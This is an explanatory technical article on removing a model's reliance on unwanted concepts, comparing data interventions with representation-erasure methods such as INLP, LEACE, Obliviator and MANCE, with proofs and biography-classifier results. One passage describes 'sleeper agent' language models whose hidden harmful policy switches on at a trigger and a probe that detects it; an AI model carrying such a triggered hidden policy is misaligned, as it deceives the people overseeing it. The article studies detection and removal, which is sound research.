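# Removing a model's reliance on an unwanted concept: changing the training data or erasing the representation

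## What it means for a model to rely on a concept

A machine-learning model relies on a concept when its output changes with the concept while everything else about the input stays the same. A concept can be any property of inputs or outputs that a model can represent, such as a patient's sex, the subject matter of virology, or deception. Developers have various reasons to remove such reliance. For example, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and a company that sells a general-purpose model may not want it to help anyone grow a pathogen.

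A developer can try to remove a model's reliance on a concept in two ways. A data intervention changes the training data by removing, rebalancing, rewriting or adding examples. Representation erasure changes the model's internal activity, or the weights that produce it, so that nothing can read or use the concept there. Judging whether either method has worked is harder than it sounds, and a classifier that predicts people's jobs illustrates why.

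### A classifier that reads biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They cut the first sentence of each biography, which states the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. For a nurse, the classifier's input would include her degree, her years in patient support and diabetes education, and the word "she".

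To find out whether the pronoun mattered, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped "she" for "he" and so on, and left the rest unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with a classifier that uses only which words occur, for 12.2% with one that averages word vectors, and for 4.6% with a neural network. These changes show reliance in the sense defined above. They point out that the swap shows what the classifier would predict if the text used the other gender's words. It doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, since men and women may describe the same career differently.

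The effect on people can be large. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would get a list that was 11.6% women. The difference between the two rates is the occupation's gender gap, which researchers have used ever since to score attempts to repair classifiers on these biographies.

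### Training, layers and probes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable values called weights, and passes a new list on. The list a layer outputs for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. In the biography classifier, the last layer turns the final representation into a score for each of the 28 occupations, and the classifier predicts the occupation with the highest score.

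Training sets the network's weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over many examples. Nobody specifies which properties of the text the network should compute. If most nurses in the training data are women, gendered words help reduce the error, and training strengthens the weights that respond to them.

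Modern language models are trained more than once. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of general text by predicting missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning is further training of that model, usually on a much smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose, such as sorting biographies by occupation. Fine-tuning also matters here because anyone who can fine-tune a model can try to put back what its developer removed.

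To find out what a representation contains, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a concept from the representation while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold. If it beats the score that comes from always guessing the commonest answer, the representation encodes the concept in some form. (When no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, the representation has linear guardedness, the goal of most erasure methods.)

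### Present, encoded, used

The biography classifier's data contain information about gender, its representation encodes that information, and its output depends on it. These are separate facts, and each can be true without the next, though people tend to infer each from the one before.

A concept can be useful for predicting the label and still be largely missing from a model's representation. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) demonstrates this with networks trained on inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which takes several layers. The hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the trained network relied mainly on the easy one, and probes could reliably recover the hard feature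 only from networks that were using it. Similarly, when networks were trained on pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, colour stayed almost perfectly readable, while shape became harder to read at some layers than it had been before training. The neglected features often remained partly readable, and these were small networks on artificial tasks, so the results don't show how often useful concepts go largely unencoded in large language models.

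The opposite mismatch, in which the representation encodes a concept that does not affect the output, is easier to find. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about as well as on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with, which earlier training had produced. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

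A more direct check is to remove the concept and see whether the model performs worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a widely studied language model, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final representation and measured how well it could still predict words. Since any damage to a representation may make predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

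| Property removed | Commonest-answer guess | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

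Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but BERT did marginally better with the boundaries removed. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tried, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with importance to the task. In the runs above, however, BERT's input included the word it had to output. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as BERT's own training does, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also use the boundaries at an earlier layer and merely carry them along afterwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that unchanged performance never quite proves that a model did not use the information, because it may have used a redundant copy elsewhere.

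Newer models show the same split. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could often recover a concept's parent category from Qwen3 14B, an open-weight language model, but changing the representation along the directions the probes found only weakly altered the words the model produced. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar work on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

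*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes could easily read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, yet swapping those parts between images did not change the model's answer. At the middle layers, the same swap did change the answer, even though probes found little there. A concept can therefore affect the output in a form that a particular probe misses, so a probe's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on it.

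### Where each approach acts

A data intervention acts on the first of the three facts, presence, before or during learning. Its strongest form is data filtering, in which the developer removes documents or tokens about an unwanted subject before training begins. The options for the biographies are milder and are applied before fine-tuning. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) deleted names and gendered words from the training texts in one version, and balanced the number of men and women within each occupation in others. In either case, the developer controls only the data and can't be sure that training on it will produce a model that no longer relies on gender.

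Deleting explicit markers of a concept does not guarantee that the concept is absent from the data. After De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles from biographies, a new classifier could still tell men's from women's with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy in a sample balanced by gender and occupation, because proxies such as "husband" remained.

Representation erasure changes the second fact, after the model has learned the concept. It can alter activations while the model runs or alter the weights permanently. *Null It Out* (2020), using the same biographies, inserts a filter before the trained network's last layer, then retrains that layer on the filtered representations.

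The argument for working at this point is strong. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a later erasure method, draws it from a basic result of information theory, that a model's output cannot carry more information about a concept than the hidden states it came from. If every route to the output passes through a layer, and that layer holds no information about gender, then the output cannot depend on gender. But practical methods may leave some of that information in the layer, because they remove only what a certain class of predictors, usually linear ones, could use. The later layers of a deep network are not linear, so they may still use what remains.

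Training can also change how a model uses a concept without changing how the concept is encoded. Orgad and colleagues froze all the weights of a pretrained language model and trained only a classification layer on top, using gender-balanced data. The measured bias fell. Because the representations had not changed, the reduction came entirely from the classification layer.

### Attributes, knowledge and dispositions

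How much it matters that a concept is still encoded depends on what the developer is trying to remove.

Gender in the biographies is an ordinary attribute with a few possible values, and a tester can change the value and watch the output. Nearly all of this research uses only two values, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. The aim is to stop certain decisions from depending on gender, with little loss of accuracy. Developers rarely want the model to have no notion of gender, since it would then get pronouns wrong. A representation that still encodes gender may be tolerable as long as nobody retrains the layers above it.

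A body of knowledge, such as virology, consists of many facts and skills and has no opposite value to swap in. It also overlaps with related knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Researchers call the knowledge to be removed the forget domain and the knowledge to be kept the retain domain. Removal succeeds if the model can no longer answer questions or give help in the forget domain but performs as before in the retain domain. Leftover encoding is much more worrying here, because one round of fine-tuning can make a model use knowledge that it still holds but does not use, and the person doing the fine-tuning may be someone the developer wanted to keep from getting that help.

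A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as deceiving users. Removing a model's knowledge of deception would be a poor way to remove the tendency, because the model needs that knowledge to recognise a scam. A disposition has been removed if the behaviour does not appear, even in situations that no tester thought of, so its removal is the hardest of these outcomes to confirm.

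A readable representation of a disposition can even be useful, because developers can monitor it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as a certain year, activates a hidden harmful policy. The researchers built a linear probe from a few contrasting question-and-answer pairs, such as "yes" and "no" to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Although they used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, the probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. They suspected that the two kinds of input produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them, and that a naturally arising disposition might be harder to detect. Even so, a developer who erased whatever the probe detected without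 ending the behaviour would lose a way to monitor it, with no benefit in return.

### Three tests

**Whether a probe can read the concept depends on the probe.** In *Null It Out*, a linear probe distinguished male-associated from female-associated word vectors with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% afterwards. A small nonlinear network trained on the same erased vectors still reached 85.0%. Stronger probes carry the opposite risk of a false positive, because a powerful enough probe can learn the answer from incidental patterns. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy on the two sets of labels.

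**Does behaviour depend on it?** The test for an attribute is some version of the pronoun swap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to chatbots, using identical résumés under different names. The method scales well. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 language models and 177 occupations, and reports that the models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. However, a finding of no bias holds only for the conditions tested. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), models that looked fair on simple prompts showed race and gender biases of up to 12% when the prompt included realistic details such as a description of the company's culture.

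**How much training brings it back?** This test measures how many fine-tuning steps or tokens, or how much computing power, it takes to restore the model's reliance on the concept. A repair can pass the behavioural test and still fail this one. Orgad and colleagues measured the correlation between the gender gap in each occupation and the share of women in it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.76. Fine-tuning on data with equal numbers of men and women, made by discarding surplus examples, cut it to 0.32. They then froze the language model's weights and retrained only the last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies, and the correlation rose to 0.70. Fine-tuning on texts without names and gendered words had lowered the correlation only to 0.70, but it was still 0.71 after the same retraining.

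Probes had already measured how easily gender could be extracted from each model, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. The ordinary model scored 4.12, the model trained on data balanced by discarding examples scored 3.57, and the model trained on data without gendered words scored 1.70. Balancing the data by duplicating examples instead raised the score to 8.52, making gender easier to extract than in the ordinary model.

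The same check applies to erasure. In *LEACE*, removing linear information about gender from BERT's representations of the biographies lowered the average gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction. Retraining can also teach a model a concept from scratch, so quick recovery is evidence of incomplete removal only if a comparable model that never had the concept would take longer to learn it.

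## Erasing a concept from a model's representations

An erasure method starts from a set of representations, each labeled with the value of the concept, such as "male" or "female" for each biography. From these it computes a function that edits any representation from the same layer. The edited representation should no longer reveal the concept's value but otherwise stay as close as possible to the original.

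### Iterative nullspace projection

The method in *Null It Out*, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats one step until nothing is left to find. It trains a linear probe to predict the concept. For a concept with two values, the probe's weights form a single vector w, so its weighted sum w·x responds only to the part of the representation x that lies along the direction w. INLP subtracts that part from every representation:

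x − w (w·x) / (w·w)

The weighted sum is now zero for every input, so this probe gives the same answer for all of them. The vectors for which the sum is zero make up the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name. But a new probe can usually find the concept in another direction. INLP trains one on the edited representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, and each removal takes away one dimension of the representation.

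INLP can destroy unrelated information while erasing a concept. Suppose a representation has two numbers, x = (z + t, t), where the concept z is +1 or −1 equally often and t is unrelated information with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives z exactly, so w = (1, −1). INLP's first round removes this direction and turns x into (t + z/2, t + z/2). If t follows a normal distribution, a new probe still gets z right 69% of the time. The second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), which erases t as well as z.

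*Null It Out* ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors and concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. That conclusion has not held up well, because *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained comparable protection against linear probes with a single projection, which removed the difference between the average male-associated and average female-associated vectors. The single projection also disturbed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did, although INLP scored better on one test of gender associations.

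### What linear guardedness requires

*LEACE* explains why one direction is enough. It proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess (linear guardedness);
- every class has the same mean representation;
- every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with every class label.

"Beats" here means achieving a lower loss, for any loss function that is convex in the predictor's scores. A loss function is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for training classifiers, is convex.

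Suppose all classes have the same mean representation. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss it would have if it gave every member the class's average score. For a linear predictor, that average score is the score of the mean representation, so it is the same for every class. Therefore no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than the best constant score.

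Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. The best constant guess gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency, p(i). If this is optimal, no small change to the weights can lower the loss, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero. For class i, that gradient is

E[(p(i) − 1(i)) x] = p(i) (E[x] − E[x | class i])

where 1(i) equals 1 for members of class i and 0 for everyone else. It vanishes only if the mean of class i equals the overall mean. The covariance of x with 1(i) is the same expression with its sign reversed, so zero covariance amounts to equal means.

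So for a concept with two values, removing the direction in which the class means differ is enough. INLP removes the probe's direction, which is usually different because a good probe also corrects for unrelated variation. In the example, the means differ along (1, 0), while the probe points along (1, −1).

### The smallest linear edit

Consider any edit that multiplies the representation by a matrix P and adds a constant. Its covariance with the concept labels is P times the original covariance, which we can write as PΣ. The edit therefore gives linear guardedness exactly when PΣ = 0. This fixes what P must send to zero and leaves everything else open. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses that freedom to minimise the mean squared distance between the edited and the original representation. The solution is

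r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which means that it rescales and rotates them until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. Q keeps only the part associated with the concept, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the method subtracts the result from x.

With two values the formula becomes easier to read. Let δ be the difference between the class means and w the direction of the best least-squares probe. Then

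r(x) = x − δ (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ)

LEACE measures the concept along the probe direction, w, but subtracts it along the difference in means, δ. INLP uses w for both steps, and plain orthogonal projection uses δ for both.

In the example, the probe's reading w·x is z, and δ points along (1, 0). LEACE subtracts (z, 0) and returns (t, t), for a mean squared change of 1. Orthogonal projection sets the first number to 0 and returns (0, t), for a mean squared change of 2, because it removes t as well as z from the first number.

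| Method | Edited version of (z + t, t) | Mean squared change | Can a linear probe still find z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (t + z/2, t + z/2) | 0.5 | Yes |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | No |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, t) | 2 | No |
| LEACE | (t, t) | 1 | No |

LEACE is optimal here. P must send (1, 0) to zero, so the output has the form (at, bt), apart from added constants, which only increase the mean squared change. Without them, the mean squared change is 1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)², which is smallest when a and b are both 1.

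The general proof works the same way. Each coordinate of LEACE's output is the closest approximation to the original coordinate among linear features uncorrelated with the concept. Because this holds for every coordinate, LEACE minimizes every weighted squared distance, so no one has to choose the weights in advance. The guarantee covers only edits of this linear form that don't use the concept label when the model runs. An edit that uses the label can stay closer to the original. A small squared distance also doesn't guarantee a small effect on what later layers compute.

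In practice, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase parts of speech (18 classes) from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. On the biographies, erasing gender from BERT's last layer lowered the accuracy of predicting occupation only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

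The choice of method also affects what researchers conclude about a model. Elazar and colleagues used INLP for the removal experiments described earlier. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 of BERT and LEACE at layer 11. Some of the INLP results probably reflected damage to BERT from removing hundreds of dimensions.

LEACE's edits are small enough to apply at every layer of a model at once, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. It fits the edits in order, from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An orthogonal method that removes the same linear information raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting each token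 from its overall frequency (2.90). Using only the orthogonal method would therefore badly overestimate how much LLaMA depends on parts of speech.

### Four points that linear erasure leaves alone

Suppose the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally common, and the concept is the product of the two coordinates, z = x₁x₂. The first two points have z = +1 and the other two have z = −1, but both classes have mean (0, 0). The covariance between the coordinates and z is therefore zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Multiplying the coordinates still recovers z perfectly, and a small nonlinear network can learn to do so.

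Even a linear predictor can beat chance accuracy when the class means are equal. A straight line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) puts three of the four points on the correct side, which is 75% accuracy against a chance level of 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy, which is convex, would still learn the constant guess. But *Null It Out* defines guardedness by accuracy, so equal class means are not sufficient under its definition.

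Real representations contain structure of this kind, which is why a nonlinear probe could still find gender in word vectors after INLP. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) studied how 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters represent biographies. They applied LEACE, then removed the two directions in which the variances of the male and female groups differed most. On average, a nonlinear probe still scored 14.8 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would.

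An obvious remedy is to add features, such as the product x₁x₂, and run linear erasure on the enlarged representation. Several kernel methods do this with a very large set of implicit features. But they protect only against predictors that are linear in those features, and *LEACE* notes that edits fitted with one kernel have not carried over well to others.

### Nonlinear methods

*Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps INLP's loop but replaces the linear probe with a neural network. It moves each representation towards the network's decision boundary, following the gradient to find the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Newer methods either directly measure how much the representations depend on the concept or restrict where edits can move them.

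**Obliviator.** The method of Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, rests on a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If a representation and a concept are independent, no function of one correlates with any function of the other. HSIC adds up squared covariances over a rich family of smooth functions, and for suitable families it is zero only under independence. To estimate it from n examples, one makes a table K of how similar each pair of representations is and a table L of how similar their concept labels are, then computes

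trace(KHLH) / n²

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. The result is large when biographies with similar representations also tend to share a gender.

Obliviator alternates two steps. First, it trains a small network whose output has low HSIC with gender and high HSIC with the original representation, and with the occupation labels if the developer has them. It then looks for functions of that output that match the original representation and the labels as closely as possible while having zero covariance with gender. These functions become the input for the next round. Akbari and colleagues erase gender gradually because erasing it all at once tends to discard weakly expressed information about the task.

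The best earlier method did not fully erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. When BERT had been fine-tuned to predict occupations, gender could still be predicted from these representations with accuracy 14 points higher than always guessing the more common gender. With the original BERT, the gap was 8 points. Obliviator closed the gap in both cases, but occupation accuracy dropped considerably.

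**A conditional autoencoder.** *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduces that drawback with a simpler design. An encoder compresses the representation into 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from those numbers and the gender label. Since the decoder already receives the gender label, the 512 numbers don't need to include gender. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the 512 numbers and gender, and uses no occupation labels.

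Simai and colleagues compared both methods on BERT's representations of the biographies, where always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | over 99% | 80.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

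The autoencoder also did better on three other models, though it didn't always bring gender accuracy close to chance. With a Llama model, it kept occupation accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was still around 63%. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, gender accuracy was near 57% for both methods, and the autoencoder kept 76.3% occupation accuracy, compared with 50% to 70% for Obliviator.

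MANCE, by Avitan and colleagues, is based on the observation that natural inputs occupy only part of the space of possible representations. If they lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface (a manifold), an edit that leaves the surface may scramble other information. For each representation, MANCE finds the nearest neighbours among unedited representations and computes the main directions in which they vary. It takes the gradient of a nonlinear gender probe, keeps only the part along those directions, and moves the representation by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. It does this 60 times, with a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the variance correction described above.

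Avitan and colleagues allowed each method to lower occupation accuracy by at most 5 points. Within that limit, MANCE++ reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to within half a point of always guessing the most common answer in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ succeeded in 3 models and Obliviator in none. A version without the surface constraint did much worse, leaving 6 to 10 points of leakage when averaged over gender and two other concepts, so the constraint seems to matter.

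These results are hard to compare with those of Simai and colleagues because neither group tested the other's method. Avitan and colleagues worked with 12,000 biographies, took representations from the middle of each model, and measured leakage with a two-layer probe. Simai and colleagues used a probe with five hidden layers, and they warn that weaker probes make erasure look more complete than it is. For each method, Avitan and colleagues also report the editing round whose leakage on the test data came closest to chance, which favours methods with many rounds to choose from. They state that their numbers are measurements under one probe and no guarantee.

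The methods also differ in how their results can be used. MANCE returns a vector of the original size, which can go straight back into the language model. Obliviator's output and the autoencoder's code may have a different size. This doesn't matter for training a new occupation classifier on top, but it is an obstacle if the goal is to keep using the language model itself without the concept.

### A probe at chance is not independence

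Simai and colleagues ran a more demanding check on representations of two sets of tweets, from which they had erased the author's race as inferred from dialect. They drew 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets and 20 of 5,000 from each set, and tested statistically whether the erased representations were independent of the race label. The test detected no dependence in any of the 1,000-tweet samples. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20 samples from one set and 10 of the 20 from the other, so a small dependence remains after erasure.

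It is not known how far this can improve. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect a representation against every nonlinear predictor without damaging it, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation stores the concept in encrypted form. Finding the concept would then require breaking the encryption, and erasing it is presumably at least as hard as finding it. There is no evident reason why a trained network would encrypt a concept, so the newer results are compatible with the conjecture, and the methods behind them may still work in ordinary cases.

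### What perfect erasure must cost

Even with unlimited computing power there is a limit to what an erased representation can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states it in terms of information theory. Let A be the concept, X the original representation, and Z an erased version computed from X alone. Write I for the information that two quantities share, in bits, and H(X|A) for the uncertainty about X that remains when one knows A. Since Z depends on A only through X,

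I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Perfect erasure means that I(Z; A) = 0. What remains is at most H(X|A), so an erased representation can keep no more than that.

The four points reach this limit. They carry two bits, of which z is one, so at most one bit can be kept without leaking z. Keeping x₁ and deleting x₂ achieves this, because x₁ alone gives no information about the product. Keeping more than one bit leaks at least the excess, so keeping 1.5 bits leaks at least half a bit.

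Even within this bound, erasure can remove information that the task needs, although a concept with two values never carries more than one bit. For example, a population might have equal numbers of men and women, where nine in ten women are nurses, nine in ten men are surgeons, and everyone else has the other job. If the representation records only gender and job, a classifier can read the job without error before erasure. After perfect erasure, any classifier must label the same share, q, of men and women as nurses. It can then be right about at most q + 0.1 of the women and 1.1 − q of the men, an average of 60%.

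An erased representation can be even worse at predicting a person's job. For example, it might record only whether the person has the usual job for their gender. This is true of nine in ten men and nine in ten women, so the representation is independent of gender. Combined with gender, it determines the job, so it keeps all the information that the bound allows. But on its own, it predicts the job no better than a coin toss.

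That useless representation would perfectly satisfy the autoencoder's training objective. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction plus independence keeps as much information as possible, but they assume that everything worth keeping is already independent of the concept, which they call an idealised assumption. In a simulation that gradually violated it, predictions of the concept stayed at chance, while the feature correlated with the concept became increasingly hard to recover.

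Occupations in the real biographies are less divided by gender than in this example, and the methods above clearly keep a good deal of occupation information. Akbari and colleagues go further. Because Obliviator lost less accuracy on newer models than on BERT, they argue that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles the two concepts and not necessarily a link in the world. That is plausible for part of the loss. If men and women really do hold different jobs, though, no model can make the rest disappear. (Developers can also ask for less, such as independence within each occupation, which brings its own difficulties with leakage inside task labels.)

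### Concepts with no neutral value

All these definitions specify only what nobody should be able to predict from the edited representation. For some concepts, a definition also needs to specify what the representation should contain instead.

In the first example, LEACE turned (z + t, t) into (t, t). This represents an input with z = 0, but no such input exists because z is always +1 or −1. The "neutral" value that replaces z also depends on the mix of examples in the data. If 90% of the examples had z = +1, LEACE would return (t + 0.8, t), because it moves both classes to the overall mean.

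Every word in a sentence has a part of speech, so there is no correct way for a language model to behave when a word has none. When scrubbing parts of speech raises LLaMA's loss, some of the increase may come from activations unlike any the model met in training, and removing random directions only partly controls for this. Gender raises the same problem in the biographies, because the dataset labels every biography with one. The problem is explicit in the autoencoder, whose decoder must be given a gender to turn the code back into a representation that the language model can use.

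Unlike some concepts, toxicity can be absent from a text, but erasing it doesn't produce the representation of a non-toxic text. LEACE gives the representations of toxic and non-toxic texts the same mean, which lies somewhere between the two original means. A developer who wants toxicity to be absent has to set the concept to its non-toxic value, which is a different operation from making it unreadable.

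## How correlated features bring an erased concept back

Most erasure methods try to make a concept unpredictable across all examples taken together. But the concepts developers want to remove often correlate with the task. For example, most nurses are women, and most patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of recovering the concept from such data.

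Imputation means guessing the concept from the task label alone. For example, a guess that a nurse is a woman will usually be right, whatever the representation contains. Conditional leakage is any information about gender that the representation adds to the job label, so it exists if the representation still separates men from women with the same job.

No edit to the representation can stop someone who has the label from imputing the concept. An edit can reduce conditional leakage, but the usual erasure methods aren't designed to do that.

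### An erased representation that gives the concept away

Suppose the task label W and the concept Z are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they agree in 75% of examples. The representation is (W, Z). Someone who knows only W can impute Z by guessing that it has the same value, and will be right 75% of the time.

The best linear probe for Z outputs the second number, which is Z itself. W averages 0.5 when Z is +1 and −0.5 when Z is −1, so the class means differ along (0.5, 1). LEACE multiplies the probe's output by (0.5, 1) and subtracts the result, (Z/2, Z), from the representation, which leaves (W − Z/2, 0).

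| W | Z | Share of examples | What remains, W − Z/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | −0.5 |

When Z is +1, the remaining number is 0.5 three times out of four and −1.5 otherwise, so it averages 0. It also averages 0 when Z is −1. The representation therefore has linear guardedness. But anyone who knows W can subtract the remaining number from it, double the result and get Z exactly. (In an example this small, a nonlinear reader doesn't even need W, since each combination leaves a different number.)

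The edit also makes the task harder. Before erasure, examples with W = +1 and W = −1 were always 2 apart in the first number. Now they are 1 apart in the common cases, where W and Z agree, and 3 apart in the rare cases, where they disagree. He and colleagues measure both task performance and leakage with the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Here, it is the chance that a random example with W = +1 has a higher first number than a random example with W = −1. If the first number also contained normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, erasure would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.83.

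### Why the two goals conflict

The problem extends beyond this example. He et al. distinguish global guardedness (linear guardedness across the whole population) from guardedness within each task label. They prove that when W and Z are binary and correlated, a representation can have both properties only if it carries no linear information about the task.

The proof is short. Take any weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and call it the score. If there is guardedness within each label, the average score depends only on the task label. Call it g₊ when W = +1 and g₋ when W = −1. Let p(z) be the share of examples with W = +1 among those with Z = z. The average score in that group is

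g₋ + p(z)(g₊ − g₋)

so the averages for Z = +1 and Z = −1 differ by

β(g₊ − g₋), where β = p(+1) − p(−1).

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since W and Z are correlated, β is not zero, so g₊ must equal g₋. The score then has the same average for both task labels, and no linear classifier trained in the usual way can use it.

A useful score will be higher on average in the group with more positive cases. Under global guardedness, the two groups must have the same average score, so a difference between groups among examples with the same label has to cancel the gap. In the example, β is 0.5 and the task labels are 2 apart, so the examples with Z = +1 would average 1 higher than those with Z = −1. LEACE cancels this by placing them 1 lower than examples with the same label and Z = −1, and this offset is the conditional leakage.

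A more sophisticated linear eraser can't avoid this conflict. He and colleagues show that the conflict also affects SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. A second part of the theorem covers nonlinear erasers, which aim for full independence from the concept. If a representation is independent of Z but still contains any information about W, it must reveal something about Z to anyone who knows W.

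An erased concept can come back even when it is uncorrelated with the task. LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued concept, but the concept may lie in different directions under different task labels.

The theorem does not apply directly to the biographies because they have 28 occupations. With that many labels, a representation could avoid the conflict by keeping only distinctions between groups of occupations with the same share of women, but it could not then tell most nurses from most surgeons. The conflict may still help explain why the gender gap largely returned when researchers refitted the occupation classifier after LEACE. The gap compares men and women in the same occupation, and global guardedness does not control differences within an occupation.

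### Erasing within each label

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the repair that He and colleagues propose, finds the direction in which the average representations of the two concept groups differ for each of the two task labels. It then removes both directions with the smallest possible linear edit.

In the example, both labels give the direction (0, 1), and TC-LEACE turns (W, Z) into (W, W/2), replacing Z with its best linear prediction from W. This keeps all the task information, but a classifier can still predict Z with 75% accuracy, the same as from W alone. This would show up as leakage in an ordinary linear probe because TC-LEACE, by design, does not preserve global guardedness.

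To fit the edit, a developer needs examples labelled with both the task and the concept. The same edit then applies to every input and needs no labels.

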